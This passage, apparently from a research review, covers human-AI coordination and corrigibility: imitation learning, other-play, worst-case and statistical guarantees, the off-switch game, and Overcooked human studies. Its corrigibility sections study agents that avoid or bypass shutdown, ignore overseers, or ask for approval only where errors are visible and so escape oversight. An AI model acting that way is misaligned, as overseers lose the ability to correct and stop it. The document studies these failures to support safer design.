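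*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the reason with a new navigation app that learns by copying an old one. The new app can match the old one perfectly on every road that obedient drivers use and still give terrible directions when one driver turns off the route, because the recordings it learned from don't show what the old app would have advised there. Tang and colleagues proved that the resulting loss can grow in proportion to the length of the game. Even an irrational move can cause this problem, as in a game from *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) where one player's irrational move leads to a state that the learner has never seen and leaves the learner open to exploitation.

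These results prove that bad games exist, but they don't prove that kitchens or junctions are among them. Freihaut and colleagues also worked mainly with zero-sum games, where one player gains whatever the other loses, whereas a cooperative human has no wish to exploit the agent. The analogy still holds in one important respect, because the agent itself searches for the clone's weaknesses during cooperative training, and the data has the same gaps whatever anyone's motives are.

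Both groups recover a guarantee by asking the expert what to do in the states that the learner reaches. For a driving agent, this would mean putting people in a driving simulator with the trained agent, recording their reactions and training again, which could take a lot of the participants' time. In the general-purpose method of Freihaut and colleagues, halving the permitted error multiplies the theoretical number of questions by 256. Halving it for cloning multiplies the number of recordings by four, in games where cloning works.

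### Levers, symmetry and other-play

Even unlimited practice with perfectly competent partners can leave an agent with the wrong convention. In the lever game of Hu and colleagues, two players score only if they pull the same lever. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Strangers who choose at random among the 1-point levers earn an average of 1/9, or about 0.11, while they would earn 0.9 if both pulled the 0.9-point lever. A varied population of partners doesn't solve this. Treutlein and colleagues note that a best response to a population of self-play agents still picks among the nine 1-point levers, because none of those partners ever pulls the 0.9-point lever.

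Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, starts from symmetry. A symmetry $\phi$ is a relabeling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the 1-point levers. Other-play trains a pair of policies $\pi^1, \pi^2$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[S(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big],$$

the average score when a random symmetry relabels the partner's side. In practice, each player sees its own shuffled version of the game. A pair that has agreed on "lever 4" gains nothing from it, since lever 4 is now a different lever for each of them. Only the 0.9 lever stays put under every shuffle, so both players learn to pull it.

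When Hu and colleagues shuffled the card colors in Hanabi, agents from separate training runs averaged 15.3 points together instead of 2.5, and their self-play score stayed at about 24. Those scores are between agents, but failing to coordinate can also affect safety. Treutlein and colleagues describe robots that avoid a collision by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. Robots trained by self-play in separate runs would crash half the time, because each run settles on left or right at random. Slowing down doesn't require agreeing on a side, so other-play leads robots to slow down as long as the delay is less bad than a 50% chance of a crash.

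Other-play requires the developer to supply the symmetries, and it doesn't rule out every private code. One of Hu and colleagues' Hanabi agents used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card", a code that still works when the colors are shuffled.

Ties between equally good plans are another problem. Treutlein and colleagues describe a game with two levers and two rounds, in which matching earns 1 point and failing to match loses 1. After the first round, each player sees which lever the other pulled. If they happened to match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch, and other-play rates the two plans equally. If one agent has learned to repeat and the other to switch, they will always fail in the second round after matching in the first. Treutlein and colleagues fixed this by adding a tie-breaking rule, but both players must use the same rule, and the goal was to coordinate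 without such prior agreements.

Other-play's most important limit with people is that it deliberately ignores names and customs. Both groups leave out conventions like the side of the road people drive on. On a perfectly symmetrical road, other-play gives an agent no reason to keep right, even if every local driver does. The 0.9 lever is also a good choice only if the partner reasons the same way, so a person who pulls the first lever in the row will score nothing with an other-play agent.

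Language models might do better because they have learned human names and customs. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a guessing game. One model sees a cat or a dog, and the other has to guess which. The first can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that its partner can see the animal. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. With no agreed code, removing the wall is best because it guarantees a net 5 points.

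Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" to mean a cat, but GPT-5.2 read it as a dog, and each model's written reasoning described its own choice as usual or natural. Text-based agents running on different models averaged well below 5 points when playing together. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of cases when the prompt said its partner was an identical copy, down from about 75%. Newer models were not reliably better, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. An assistant fails in a similar way when it guesses which folder to delete to avoid the small inconvenience of asking. Hayler and colleagues got the models to take the guaranteed 5 points by giving them all the same written principles of coordination. No people took part, and a human partner would not have read those principles.

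### People who adapt to the agent

There is less evidence that people change in response to an agent. Carroll and colleagues guessed that people learned the self-play agents' habits in Overcooked, and their results fit that guess but don't establish it. A direct test would record how the same people's choices changed over many games with one unchanging agent. Hu and colleagues guarded against this effect in Hanabi by having half of their players start with one bot and half with the other, so that practice would not favor either bot.

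Drivers' adaptation to an agent can reduce or increase crashes. Suppose drivers learn that the agent at the junction always goes, and they start yielding 95% of the time instead of 80%. Crashes fall back to 5%, and drivers now yield as often as the agent had mistakenly expected, but only after many accidents. Now suppose instead that the first version of the agent always yields, and drivers get used to this and yield to it only half the time. If the developer then releases a version that goes first, relying on recordings made before this change, when people yielded 95% of the time, it will crash in half of its encounters.

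### Worst-case guarantees

Since nobody can list every human habit, some researchers look for guarantees that hold across many partners. The minimax-Bayes approach of Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, trains an agent against the least favorable mix of partners. An adversary chooses the probability $\beta(P)$ of meeting each training partner $P$, and the agent solves

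$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\beta} \sum_P \beta(P)\, S(\pi, P).$$

The resulting agent is guaranteed a minimum average score with any mix of the training partners. A second version minimizes the largest regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score with a given partner.

At the junction, two training partners are enough, one who always yields and one who always goes. Every other driver is a mix of the two, such as one who yields 80% of the time, so the worst-case guarantee covers every possible driver. The policy with the best worst-case score is to go one time in twelve, which averages $1/12$ whatever the other driver does. Minimizing the largest regret gives the same policy. This agent still crashes in 8.3% of its encounters with a driver who always goes. An agent that always yields would never crash, but its worst-case score is lower because it scores 0 with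 a partner who also always yields. A worst-case guarantee on the score therefore doesn't guarantee safety unless the developer puts the crash rate itself into the objective or sets a limit on it.

This coverage is also specific to a game with one decision. With 400 decisions between two actions, there are $2^{400}$ possible partners who follow a fixed sequence of moves, and still more who react to what happens. Any practical set of training partners is a tiny sample of these, and the guarantee assumes that future partners are mixes of that sample, which real people are not.

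Villin and colleagues' cooking experiment gives an idea of how much a change of partners can matter. They built two populations of ten simulated cooks in the same way, changing only the random seed, and trained agents with one of them. The minimax agent's lowest score, in points for soup, was 225 across the training lineups but 66 with the other population. Minimax training still helped, since an agent trained on an equal mix of partners had lowest scores of 97 and 34. On a separate public set of test partners, also simulated, the minimax agent's lowest score was again 225.

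Villin and colleagues also extend the guarantee to new partners who resemble the training partners. If every new partner is within $\varepsilon$ of some training partner, the guaranteed score drops by at most $\varepsilon T^2 r/2$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $r$ is the largest reward in a single step. Their $\varepsilon$ is twice the usual total variation distance. For partners who differ by a total variation of 0.01 over 400 steps, the permitted drop is $1{,}600r$, which is four times the most the agent could earn in the whole game, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case.

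The guarantee is empty even in the three-round version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. This is because the guaranteed score was only 3 and the permitted drop is 11.25 points. In the test, the agent still scored at least 3 with every new partner because it mostly betrayed them, which earns at least a point per round no matter what they do. With some partners it scored 9 points below the best possible score, while the version trained to minimize regret was never more than 4.35 below.

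### Statistical guarantees

Seldonian reinforcement learning takes a different route. The user defines an undesirable behavior and a confidence level, and the algorithm returns a policy only if past data shows, at that confidence, that the policy meets the limit. Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025), in *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, adapted the idea to unfamiliar teammates. Their algorithm needs games recorded with earlier versions of the agent, whose action probabilities are known. To judge a new candidate, it reweights each recorded game by

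$$\prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

so that games in which the old agent acted as the new one would count for more. It then computes a cautious estimate of how well each candidate meets the limit and picks the highest-scoring candidate that passes. If none passes, it returns "no solution".

This method would probably have caught the problem at the junction. If an earlier agent went first in half of its encounters with real drivers, the recordings would show that going first leads to a crash 20% of the time. With enough recordings and a crash limit of, say, 1%, the algorithm would reject a candidate that always goes first. The developer doesn't need an accurate model of people. Zorzi and colleagues do use a list of possible teammate types to make their estimates more precise, but because the earlier agent's probabilities are known, a wrong guess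 about types makes the estimates noisier but not biased.

Zorzi and colleagues' method needs the assumptions that a teammate's choice in a given situation doesn't depend on which policy the agent follows, and that teammates behave the same after data collection as during it. These assumptions are reasonable for a single encounter with an unmarked car, since the other driver can't tell which software is running. They are much less reasonable for drivers who recognize the car and have learned what it does, or for someone who works with the same assistant every day. The guarantee also applies to an average over encounters, so a policy could pass and still be dangerous for a minority of people.

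Zorzi and colleagues tested the algorithm only with hand-written teammates that never changed, which satisfies the assumption by design. They set limits on how often the players agreed or how much reward they earned, not on harm. In a simple coordination game, choosing the candidate with the best estimated score without running the check led to an unacceptable policy in 10% to 25% of runs, while their algorithm never chose one. In a two-player version of blackjack, it needed about 5,000 recorded games before it returned any policy. Serious crashes are far rarer than disagreements over a card, so enforcing a limit on crashes would take far more data. That data would also have to come from real encounters in which an earlier agent sometimes went first.

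## Accepting correction when the model of the person is wrong

The agent at the junction misjudged how often people yield. An agent can also misjudge how well people supervise it, and may then learn to ignore them when they tell it to stop. This mistake is especially serious because stopping the agent can limit the damage from its other errors.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when an agent gains by letting a person switch it off. The agent is considering an action worth $U$ to the person, and it wants what is best for the person but doesn't know $U$. It has three options:

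- act at once without consulting the person, which yields $U$;
- propose the action and wait, so that the person either allows it, which yields $U$, or switches the agent off, which yields 0;
- switch itself off, which yields 0.

If the person always decides correctly, waiting ensures that only good actions go ahead. Waiting is then never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative.

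Real people make mistakes, so let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}.$$

When the agent's belief about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, this becomes

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

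Here $\pi'(U)$ is how steeply the chance of permission rises with the action's value, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the agent's best guess. The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow the action's value. The second term is what the agent would lose if people overruled it at random. If a simulated overseer presses stop at random, the first term is zero and the agent has no reason to wait.

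An agent that is certain of $U$ has reason to wait for a person's decision only if that person never errs. Not waiting is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler a big red off switch.

### A worked example

Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2. Acting alone yields $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$ on average. If the agent defers to a person who makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, the average is

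$$0.8(1-e) - 0.4e = 0.8 - 1.2e,$$

which is more than 0.4 only if $e$ is below 1/3.

A developer trains the agent with a crude simulated overseer that is wrong 40% of the time. Deferring to it yields only 0.32, so the agent learns to act without waiting. Real people are wrong only 10% of the time, so deferring to them would have yielded 0.68 and cut bad actions from 20% of cases to 2%.

| | Average score | Bad action carried out | Good action blocked |
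|---|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | 0.40 | 20% of cases | 0% of cases |
| Deferring, $e = 0.1$ | 0.68 | 2% | 8% |
| Deferring, $e = 0.4$ | 0.32 | 8% | 32% |

Even the crude overseer would have prevented more than half of the bad actions. The agent learned to ignore it because it also blocked so many good ones, and both affect the score.

Overrating people is the less harmful mistake in this example. An agent trained with a perfect overseer will also defer to people who are wrong 40% of the time. It loses 0.08 points per decision but still carries out fewer bad actions than it would alone. A developer who is unsure how reliable people are might therefore prefer to overrate them, at least where stopping is harmless. Stopping a car on a level crossing, for example, is dangerous. An agent trained with overseers who are never wrong may also learn that every challenge means it has made a mistake.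 *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model that assumes this may give in to a person who is mistaken.

The threshold also depends on the agent's confidence. If the agent is 98% sure that the action is good, deferring is worthwhile only when the person is wrong less than about 4% of the time. Such an agent would ignore real people even if its model of them were perfectly accurate. A developer can make the agent less confident, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the agent is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Adding uncertainty beyond that point makes the agent more willing to accept correction but less useful.

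### Real overseers don't have one error rate

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With the noise parameter in their model set to 1, a person would wrongly block an action worth +1 in 27% of cases but wrongly allow one worth −2 in 12%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the theory to any pattern of errors and called the original assumptions typically unrealistic.

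Recent human studies support that criticism. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw programming agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often not the ones that would have exposed a silent defect. The share of defects they caught varied a lot between tasks, but their confidence hardly changed. The way people give approval also matters. In an early sample from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), the share of overreach blocked was 25 percentage points lower for people who set rules in advance than for people in a human-in-the-loop condition. Only 16 people in that sample set rules, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

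A simulated overseer can be right on average but wrong about the decisions that matter. Suppose people are wrong 10% of the time about visible defects and 40% of the time about silent ones. An agent that can tell the two apart scores best by asking for approval only when a defect would be visible, so it would escape oversight on the silent defects that people are already less likely to catch.

People may also know less than the agent does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* adds private information to the model and finds that even an agent helping a perfectly rational person sometimes avoids shutdown.

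### Carey's objection

A perfect model of the overseer doesn't help if the agent's own goals are wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) makes this objection to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an agent learns a person's goals from the person's actions.

In Carey's example, an agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. One agent in ten has a sign error in its reward function and values the −50 outcome at +54. That agent takes the risky action whatever the person orders. The −50 outcome happens in 5% of games and lowers the average score by 2.5 points. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the person does. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty agent has no incentive to obey it.

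In the worked example, the same error would turn the −2 into +2. The agent would then value the action at 1.2 on average and see no possible outcome in which stopping was better, so it would expect no benefit from deferring even to an overseer who was never wrong.

Carey considers several repairs. Forcing the agent to obey shutdown commands raises the average to 0.9, because the person can order the safe action and stop any agent that disobeys. But if the faulty agent can bypass the point where the button works, it does. A large reward for shutting down makes the healthy agents shut down too. Giving the agent exactly the reward it would have received by continuing works only if avoiding the button lowers its total reward. If avoiding the button brings even a tiny benefit, the agent avoids it.

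Carey concludes that the theorems about uncertain agents are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He proposes a small, verified shutdown module that the agent has no incentive to remove and that works even when the rest of the system contains errors. He thinks CIRL could describe such a system, but he doesn't build one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed wrong models of the person as future work. They also noted that an agent with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not value learning, or might doubt that it will learn what people want.

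Other proposals would make deference part of the agent's goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) identifies a small set of utilities under which an agent is guaranteed to accept correction in a version of the off-switch game. The guarantee holds only if the agent has those utilities, so a programming error could break it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that rewarding deference and penalizing shutdown avoidance in training could plausibly make an agent's acceptance of correction stable. But if simulated people give the corrections in that training, the agent may learn to defer only to people who act like the simulated ones.

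### When obedience is a mistake

Accepting every order isn't ideal either. A self-driving car should give up control to an owner who thinks it is driving too fast in snow, but not to a child who switches on manual mode by accident. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that when people sometimes give bad orders, a robot with a correct model can do better by inferring what they want than by always obeying, but only if it sometimes disobeys.

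Misjudging a person's reliability can change what a robot does if it weighs orders against its prior beliefs, because it gives orders less weight when it thinks the person is careless. A maximum-likelihood robot, which uses no prior and picks the preferences that best explain the orders, takes the same actions whatever level of reliability it assumes. A wrong level multiplies all of its estimated preferences by the same factor, so the ranking of actions stays the same. This holds only if people's mistakes follow the assumed pattern, in which worse orders are less likely.

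Leaving out something the person cares about does more damage than including something irrelevant. A delivery robot whose model leaves out noise will treat an order to avoid a quiet street as a mistake. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with such gaps obeyed too little and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots that considered irrelevant factors obeyed more and still did better than one that always obeyed.

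Milli and colleagues therefore suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys, say, its first ten orders and checks whether the preferences it infers from each order would have led it to the same action. If the actions often differ, the robot's model of the person is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying.

Carey replies that a robot can pass this test and still be dangerous. If it can't tell a better action from a worse one, it will seem to predict every order correctly during the trial and keep choosing the worse action afterward. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will ignore shutdown orders permanently. Neither side tested real people.

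### Literal and pedagogic people

People may also choose their actions to teach the robot. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares literal people, who just do what they want done, with pedagogic people, who choose actions that show the robot what they want. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is teaching.

Suppose a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement equally often, but a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Both avoid the grass if it is forbidden. The robot starts from even odds and sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it now gives a one-in-three chance that grass is allowed. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it is certain that grass is forbidden. When the person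 is actually literal, that certainty may be wrong, because grass may still be allowed.

Milli and Dragan proved that in any game with a shared reward,

$$S(R_P, H_P) \ge S(R_L, H_P) \ge S(R_L, H_L) \ge S(R_P, H_L),$$

where $R$ is the robot, $H$ the person, and the subscripts mean pedagogic and literal. The first and last steps hold because each robot is a best response to the kind of person it assumes. The middle step holds because a person who teaches a literal robot does at least as well as one who doesn't. Wrongly assuming that a person is teaching is therefore never better than wrongly assuming that they are not.

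They checked this with recordings of 60 people from an earlier experiment. Each person moved through a grid of tiles in three colors, and each color was either safe or lost the person points. Some people earned points only for their own moves, while others knew that a learner would watch them and could earn them a bonus. The robots then had to infer which colors were safe.

With simulated teachers, the pedagogic robot was more accurate than the literal one. With real people who were trying to teach, it was slightly less accurate, though the difference was not statistically significant. A developer who tested only with simulated people would have picked the pedagogic robot, which had no advantage with real people. Part of the reason is that people varied, and the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of those who were asked to teach. Simulating that mix lowered the pedagogic robot's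 accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot's, but it didn't explain the whole drop.

A more accurate model of people didn't fix the problem. Milli and Dragan proved that a model can be better at predicting behavior but worse for inferring goals. It can gain accuracy by predicting habits that are the same whatever the person wants, which doesn't help it infer the goal. The experiment measured how well robots inferred goals, not whether they would stop when told to.

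Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that literal robots can be harder to correct. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The person wants both remaining blocks at the side, but the robot assigns an 80% probability to the person wanting one on top and one at the side. A block at the side fits both plans, so when the person places one there, the literal robot raises its probability for the person's real goal only from 20% to 33% and puts its own block on top. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot places its block at the side, so the shape is wrong either way.

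A pedagogic robot reasons that a person who wanted a block on top would have put one there, since that move is unambiguous, so it reads the side move as a signal and builds the right shape. But a literal person who wants one block in each place may also start at the side, and the robot will then build the wrong shape. The example therefore doesn't remove Milli and Dragan's concern. It also involved no human participants, and "correction" in it means steering the robot toward another goal. A stop button would have prevented the wrong shape with either robot.

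### AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied these ideas to a much larger task and tested the result with people. The assistant helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan, which is one of more than $10^{400}$ possibilities. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

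Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people, who worked alone in half the sessions and with an experienced human helper in the other half. A clone trained on these sessions predicted people's moves well but built too slowly, completing 41% of a house in ten minutes, while real people completed 80%. Models that only maximized the score finished nearly the whole house in that time but predicted people's moves poorly. The best compromise combined the clone with a search that looked ahead for good moves. It completed 75% of the house, and they trained the final assistant with it.

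The assistant learns to predict the plan and the person's next move, and uses those predictions to choose its own moves. With the simulated builder, it placed about a quarter of the house and reduced the builder's own block changes from 245 to 179.

Sixteen people each built the same house several times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate the human helper, and with a human expert. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer block changes with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone.

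This is good evidence that helpfulness carried over from a simulated builder to real people, but the evidence on correction is weaker. Participants liked that when they broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often removed the rest. In one case, the assistant had built the walls too tall and lowered them after the player broke a single block. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't measure how often this happened or how often the assistant missed a correction. The game also has no stop command, so a player can overrule the assistant only by undoing its work.

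Some versions of an earlier training method rewarded the assistant only for its own moves, which made learning easier. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could encourage an assistant to keep the person from taking actions so that it can take them itself.

### Simulated corrections and real ones

No known 2026 study trains an agent to defer to simulated overseers and then tests that deference with real people. *TellOnce* (2026) comes closest. It uses simulated users to correct programming agents and compares their corrections with those of five AI researchers. The simulator was good at judging when to step in, and stayed silent at 94% of the moments when the researchers had not corrected the agent. When the researchers did correct the agent, the simulator identified the preference behind the correction only 67% of the time. An agent trained with such a simulator could therefore learn to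 stop at the right moments but change the wrong thing. The comparison does not test whether an agent trained this way accepts correction from people.

A direct test would also have to observe what agents do. *DelegationBench* (2026) gave language models 156 invented scenarios in which an agent must either act or ask the user first. Every model tested stopped to ask less often when acting than when only judging a proposed action.

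## Overcooked: simulated partners and people compared

Several groups have compared simulated and real teammates in Overcooked, but no study has compared simulated and real overseers in this way. The groups trained agents, then paired them first with a held-out clone of human play and later with people in the same kitchens. Zhang and colleagues counted more than 700 papers that have used the game to study zero-shot coordination.

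The main result in all of these studies is the number of soups delivered, which is not a safety outcome. A pair can deliver many soups because the person keeps moving out of the agent's way. Some studies also counted collisions or asked people whether the agent obstructed them, which are more direct measures of whether agents yield.

The five standard kitchens differ in how much the cooks can obstruct each other:

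- Cramped Room is a small shared room with one pot.
- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop in which the cooks block each other unless they go the same way round.
- Counter Circuit is a longer loop around a counter, and the cooks can pass onions across it.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a separate room. Either cook can make soup alone, but each room suits a different part of the job.
- Forced Coordination also separates the cooks. One has the onions and plates, and the other has the pots and the serving counter.

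### Self-play against a cloned partner

Carroll and colleagues compared three kinds of agent: one trained by self-play, one trained in a population of three agents that learned together, and one trained with a clone of human play. With the held-out proxy, the self-play and population agents scored far lower than they did with their own kind, and had trouble matching even a plain clone. The clone-trained agent did much better, and came closer to the score of an agent trained with the held-out proxy itself.

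In the test with people, 60 participants each played all five kitchens with only one kind of agent. The clone-trained agent scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better rival in the other two. Its overall lead over both rivals was statistically significant, and in some kitchens it did better with a person than two people did together.

The same kind of agent therefore did best with both the proxy and people, although its lead was smaller with people. It is hard to say how much smaller, because the proxy and the people were paired with slightly different agents. After the human study, Carroll and colleagues improved their training settings and updated the simulated results, but they didn't repeat the study.

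Carroll and colleagues also left 41 games out of the human results. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early, and in others the person made no real attempt to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way, possibly to find out what would break it. When they analyzed all the data, the lead over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Leaving those games out is reasonable in a study of teamwork, but they may be the most useful games for a safety test, because some people will deliberately step in front of a machine to see what it does.

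A separate experiment shows that a small error in the model of a person can greatly reduce the score. Carroll and colleagues built a planner that searched for the best moves given a model of its partner. It did well when its model was the same clone it was playing with. When it planned with one clone and played with another, built from different recordings of the same game, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. The clones in this experiment always took their most likely action, which made loops more likely than they would be with people.

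The agents' behavior around people is closer to a safety result, though Carroll and colleagues present these observations as speculative. In Cramped Room, the self-play and population agents always carried soup to the counter by the same path, even when a person was standing in it, and people learned to keep out of the way. The clone-trained agent, which had trained with a model of human play, was more flexible but gave way only some of the time. In Coordination Ring, it tended to follow the person's choice of route when it was carrying onions, but when it was carrying a plate to collect soup, it kept to the shorter path even if someone was in the way.

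### Fictitious Co-Play and the need for human data

Strouse and colleagues found that an agent can work well with people without human data, although the results above might suggest otherwise. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), trains an agent with self-play partners at several stages of skill. In their study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games across the five kitchens with agents from different methods, and after every two games said which of the two partners they preferred.

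FCP delivered the most soups with the held-out clone, even though one rival had trained with the same kind of clone. It also delivered the most with people (p < 0.001 against each rival), and no rival clearly beat it in any single kitchen. When Strouse and colleagues removed the less skilled partners from FCP's training, its deliveries fell sharply with the clone and significantly with people, so in this case results with the clone correctly predicted which part of the training mattered.

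The comparison isn't quite a fair test of human data, though. Strouse and colleagues had five recorded games per kitchen and used half of them to train the clone. FCP beat an agent that had learned from very little human play, and with a better clone that agent might have matched FCP. The researchers also used human recordings to help choose which agents people would play with.

Strouse and colleagues also found that people preferred the clone-trained agent to one trained through population play (p = 0.003), although both delivered about as many soups with people. In population play, 32 agents train with one another and without human data. This result suggests that people's preferences depend on more than the number of soups delivered. Strouse and colleagues also warn that their method may produce poor partners if the reward doesn't match how people approach the task. If people mind being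 obstructed but the reward is only for soup, the training doesn't directly represent that preference.

### Later methods

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, introduced COLE, which adds agents to a population one at a time and trains each new one most often with the members that others cooperate with worst. They recruited 148 students and kept valid responses from 130, more than half of whom had never played the Overcooked video game. Each participant played every kitchen twice, once with COLE and once with one of four rivals, so roughly 32 people played with each rival.

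COLE scored highest in all five kitchens with the held-out clone. With people, it led clearly in Asymmetric Advantages, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. In Cramped Room, it scored about the same as every rival except self-play. In Coordination Ring, it scored slightly below the Maximum Entropy Population (MEP), a method that rewards partners for unusual actions.

Several of the methods described earlier also did well in their developers' tests with people. Sarkar and colleagues tested CoMeDi with 25 people, who also played with a human expert, and reported that it surpassed human-level performance. Liang and colleagues found that GAMMA improved results with people whether its model had learned from simulated or human games. Chaudhary and colleagues tested their adversarial method, GOAT, with 40 people and reported the best results among the methods they compared. Yu and colleagues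 reported the same for hidden-utility self-play, which people also rated the most helpful. Jha and colleagues found that Cross-Environment Cooperation, which trains by self-play in constantly changing kitchens, did better with people than strong competing methods.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, varied their simulated partners by penalizing them for entering chosen states, which forced them to find other ways to do the job. Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven agents in each of five kitchens. The state-blocking agent scored highest in all five kitchens, both with the clone and people.

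Zhang and colleagues tested Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), which varies both partners and kitchens during training, with 73 people. Each person was assigned to either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit and played one 200-step game with each of six agents. CECP scored significantly higher than every other agent, even though it had never trained in either kitchen and all the others except the Cross-Environment Cooperation agent had trained specifically for the kitchens used in the test. CECP also ranked first with clones across all five kitchens combined, but there are no human results for the other three kitchens.

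*Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) tested an agent called IAD, which switches between a few learned skills to suit its partner. The human study compared IAD only with HiPT, an earlier method of the same type. Thirty people took part, and 24 completed the sessions with both agents. IAD scored higher than HiPT in every kitchen, both with the clone and with people.

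| Study | People | Kitchens played by people | Agents that people met | Best with the cloned proxy | Best with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 | 5 | Clone-trained, self-play, small population | Clone-trained | Clone-trained in three kitchens, roughly tied in two |
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | 5 | FCP, FCP without less skilled partners, clone-trained, population play, self-play | FCP | FCP |
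| Li and colleagues | 130 | 5 | COLE, MEP, FCP, small population, self-play | COLE in all five | COLE in three, roughly tied in one, MEP in one |
| Kang and colleagues | 40 | 5 | State blocking, E3T, MEP, FCP, GAMMA, Cross-Environment Cooperation, self-play | State blocking in all five | State blocking in all five |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | 2 | CECP, Cross-Environment Cooperation, CoMeDi, FCP, MEP, PACE | CECP, averaged over five | CECP in both |
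| Ahmad and colleagues | 24 | 5 | IAD, HiPT | IAD in all five | IAD in all five |

In the table, the same method nearly always won with cloned proxies and with people, but this is weak evidence that the proxies can rank agents that are equally well tuned. In every row, the overall winner is the method that the study set out to promote. Developers know their own method best and tend to tune it most carefully. Kang and colleagues, for example, chose the settings of the state-blocking agent separately for each kitchen. A well-tuned agent is likely to beat less carefully tuned rivals with any kind of partner.

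Some of the earlier winners did less well in later tests by other groups. In Kang and colleagues' study, people delivered about 1.4 soups per game with GAMMA and 2.9 with state blocking. In Zhang and colleagues' study, CoMeDi and Cross-Environment Cooperation both did significantly worse than CECP.

### Where clones and people disagreed

Ahmad and colleagues' results allow a direct comparison, because they give average scores for the same two agents with the clone and with people:

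| Kitchen | HiPT with clone | HiPT with people | IAD with clone | IAD with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 93 | 80 | 149 | 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 66 | 136 | 124 | 198 |
| Coordination Ring | 78 | 46 | 97 | 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 35 | 40 | 44 | 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 25 | 20 | 35 | 35 |

IAD outscored the other agent in every layout, by 25% to 88% with the clone and by 30% to 75% with people. (Ahmad and colleagues' text puts the improvement with people at 22% to 47%, which doesn't match their own scores.) A developer relying on the clone's scores would expect IAD to earn more than twice as much in Coordination Ring as in Counter Circuit, but with people it earned slightly less in Coordination Ring.

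The direction of the errors also varied by layout. The clone overrated both agents in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, where the cooks compete for very little space, and badly underrated them in Asymmetric Advantages, where the cooks can't bump into each other. This fits the idea that clones poorly predict how people and agents share space. But Counter Circuit doesn't fit, since the cooks share a loop there and the clone underrated both agents. The pattern is only a hint because it comes from just 24 people and two agents.

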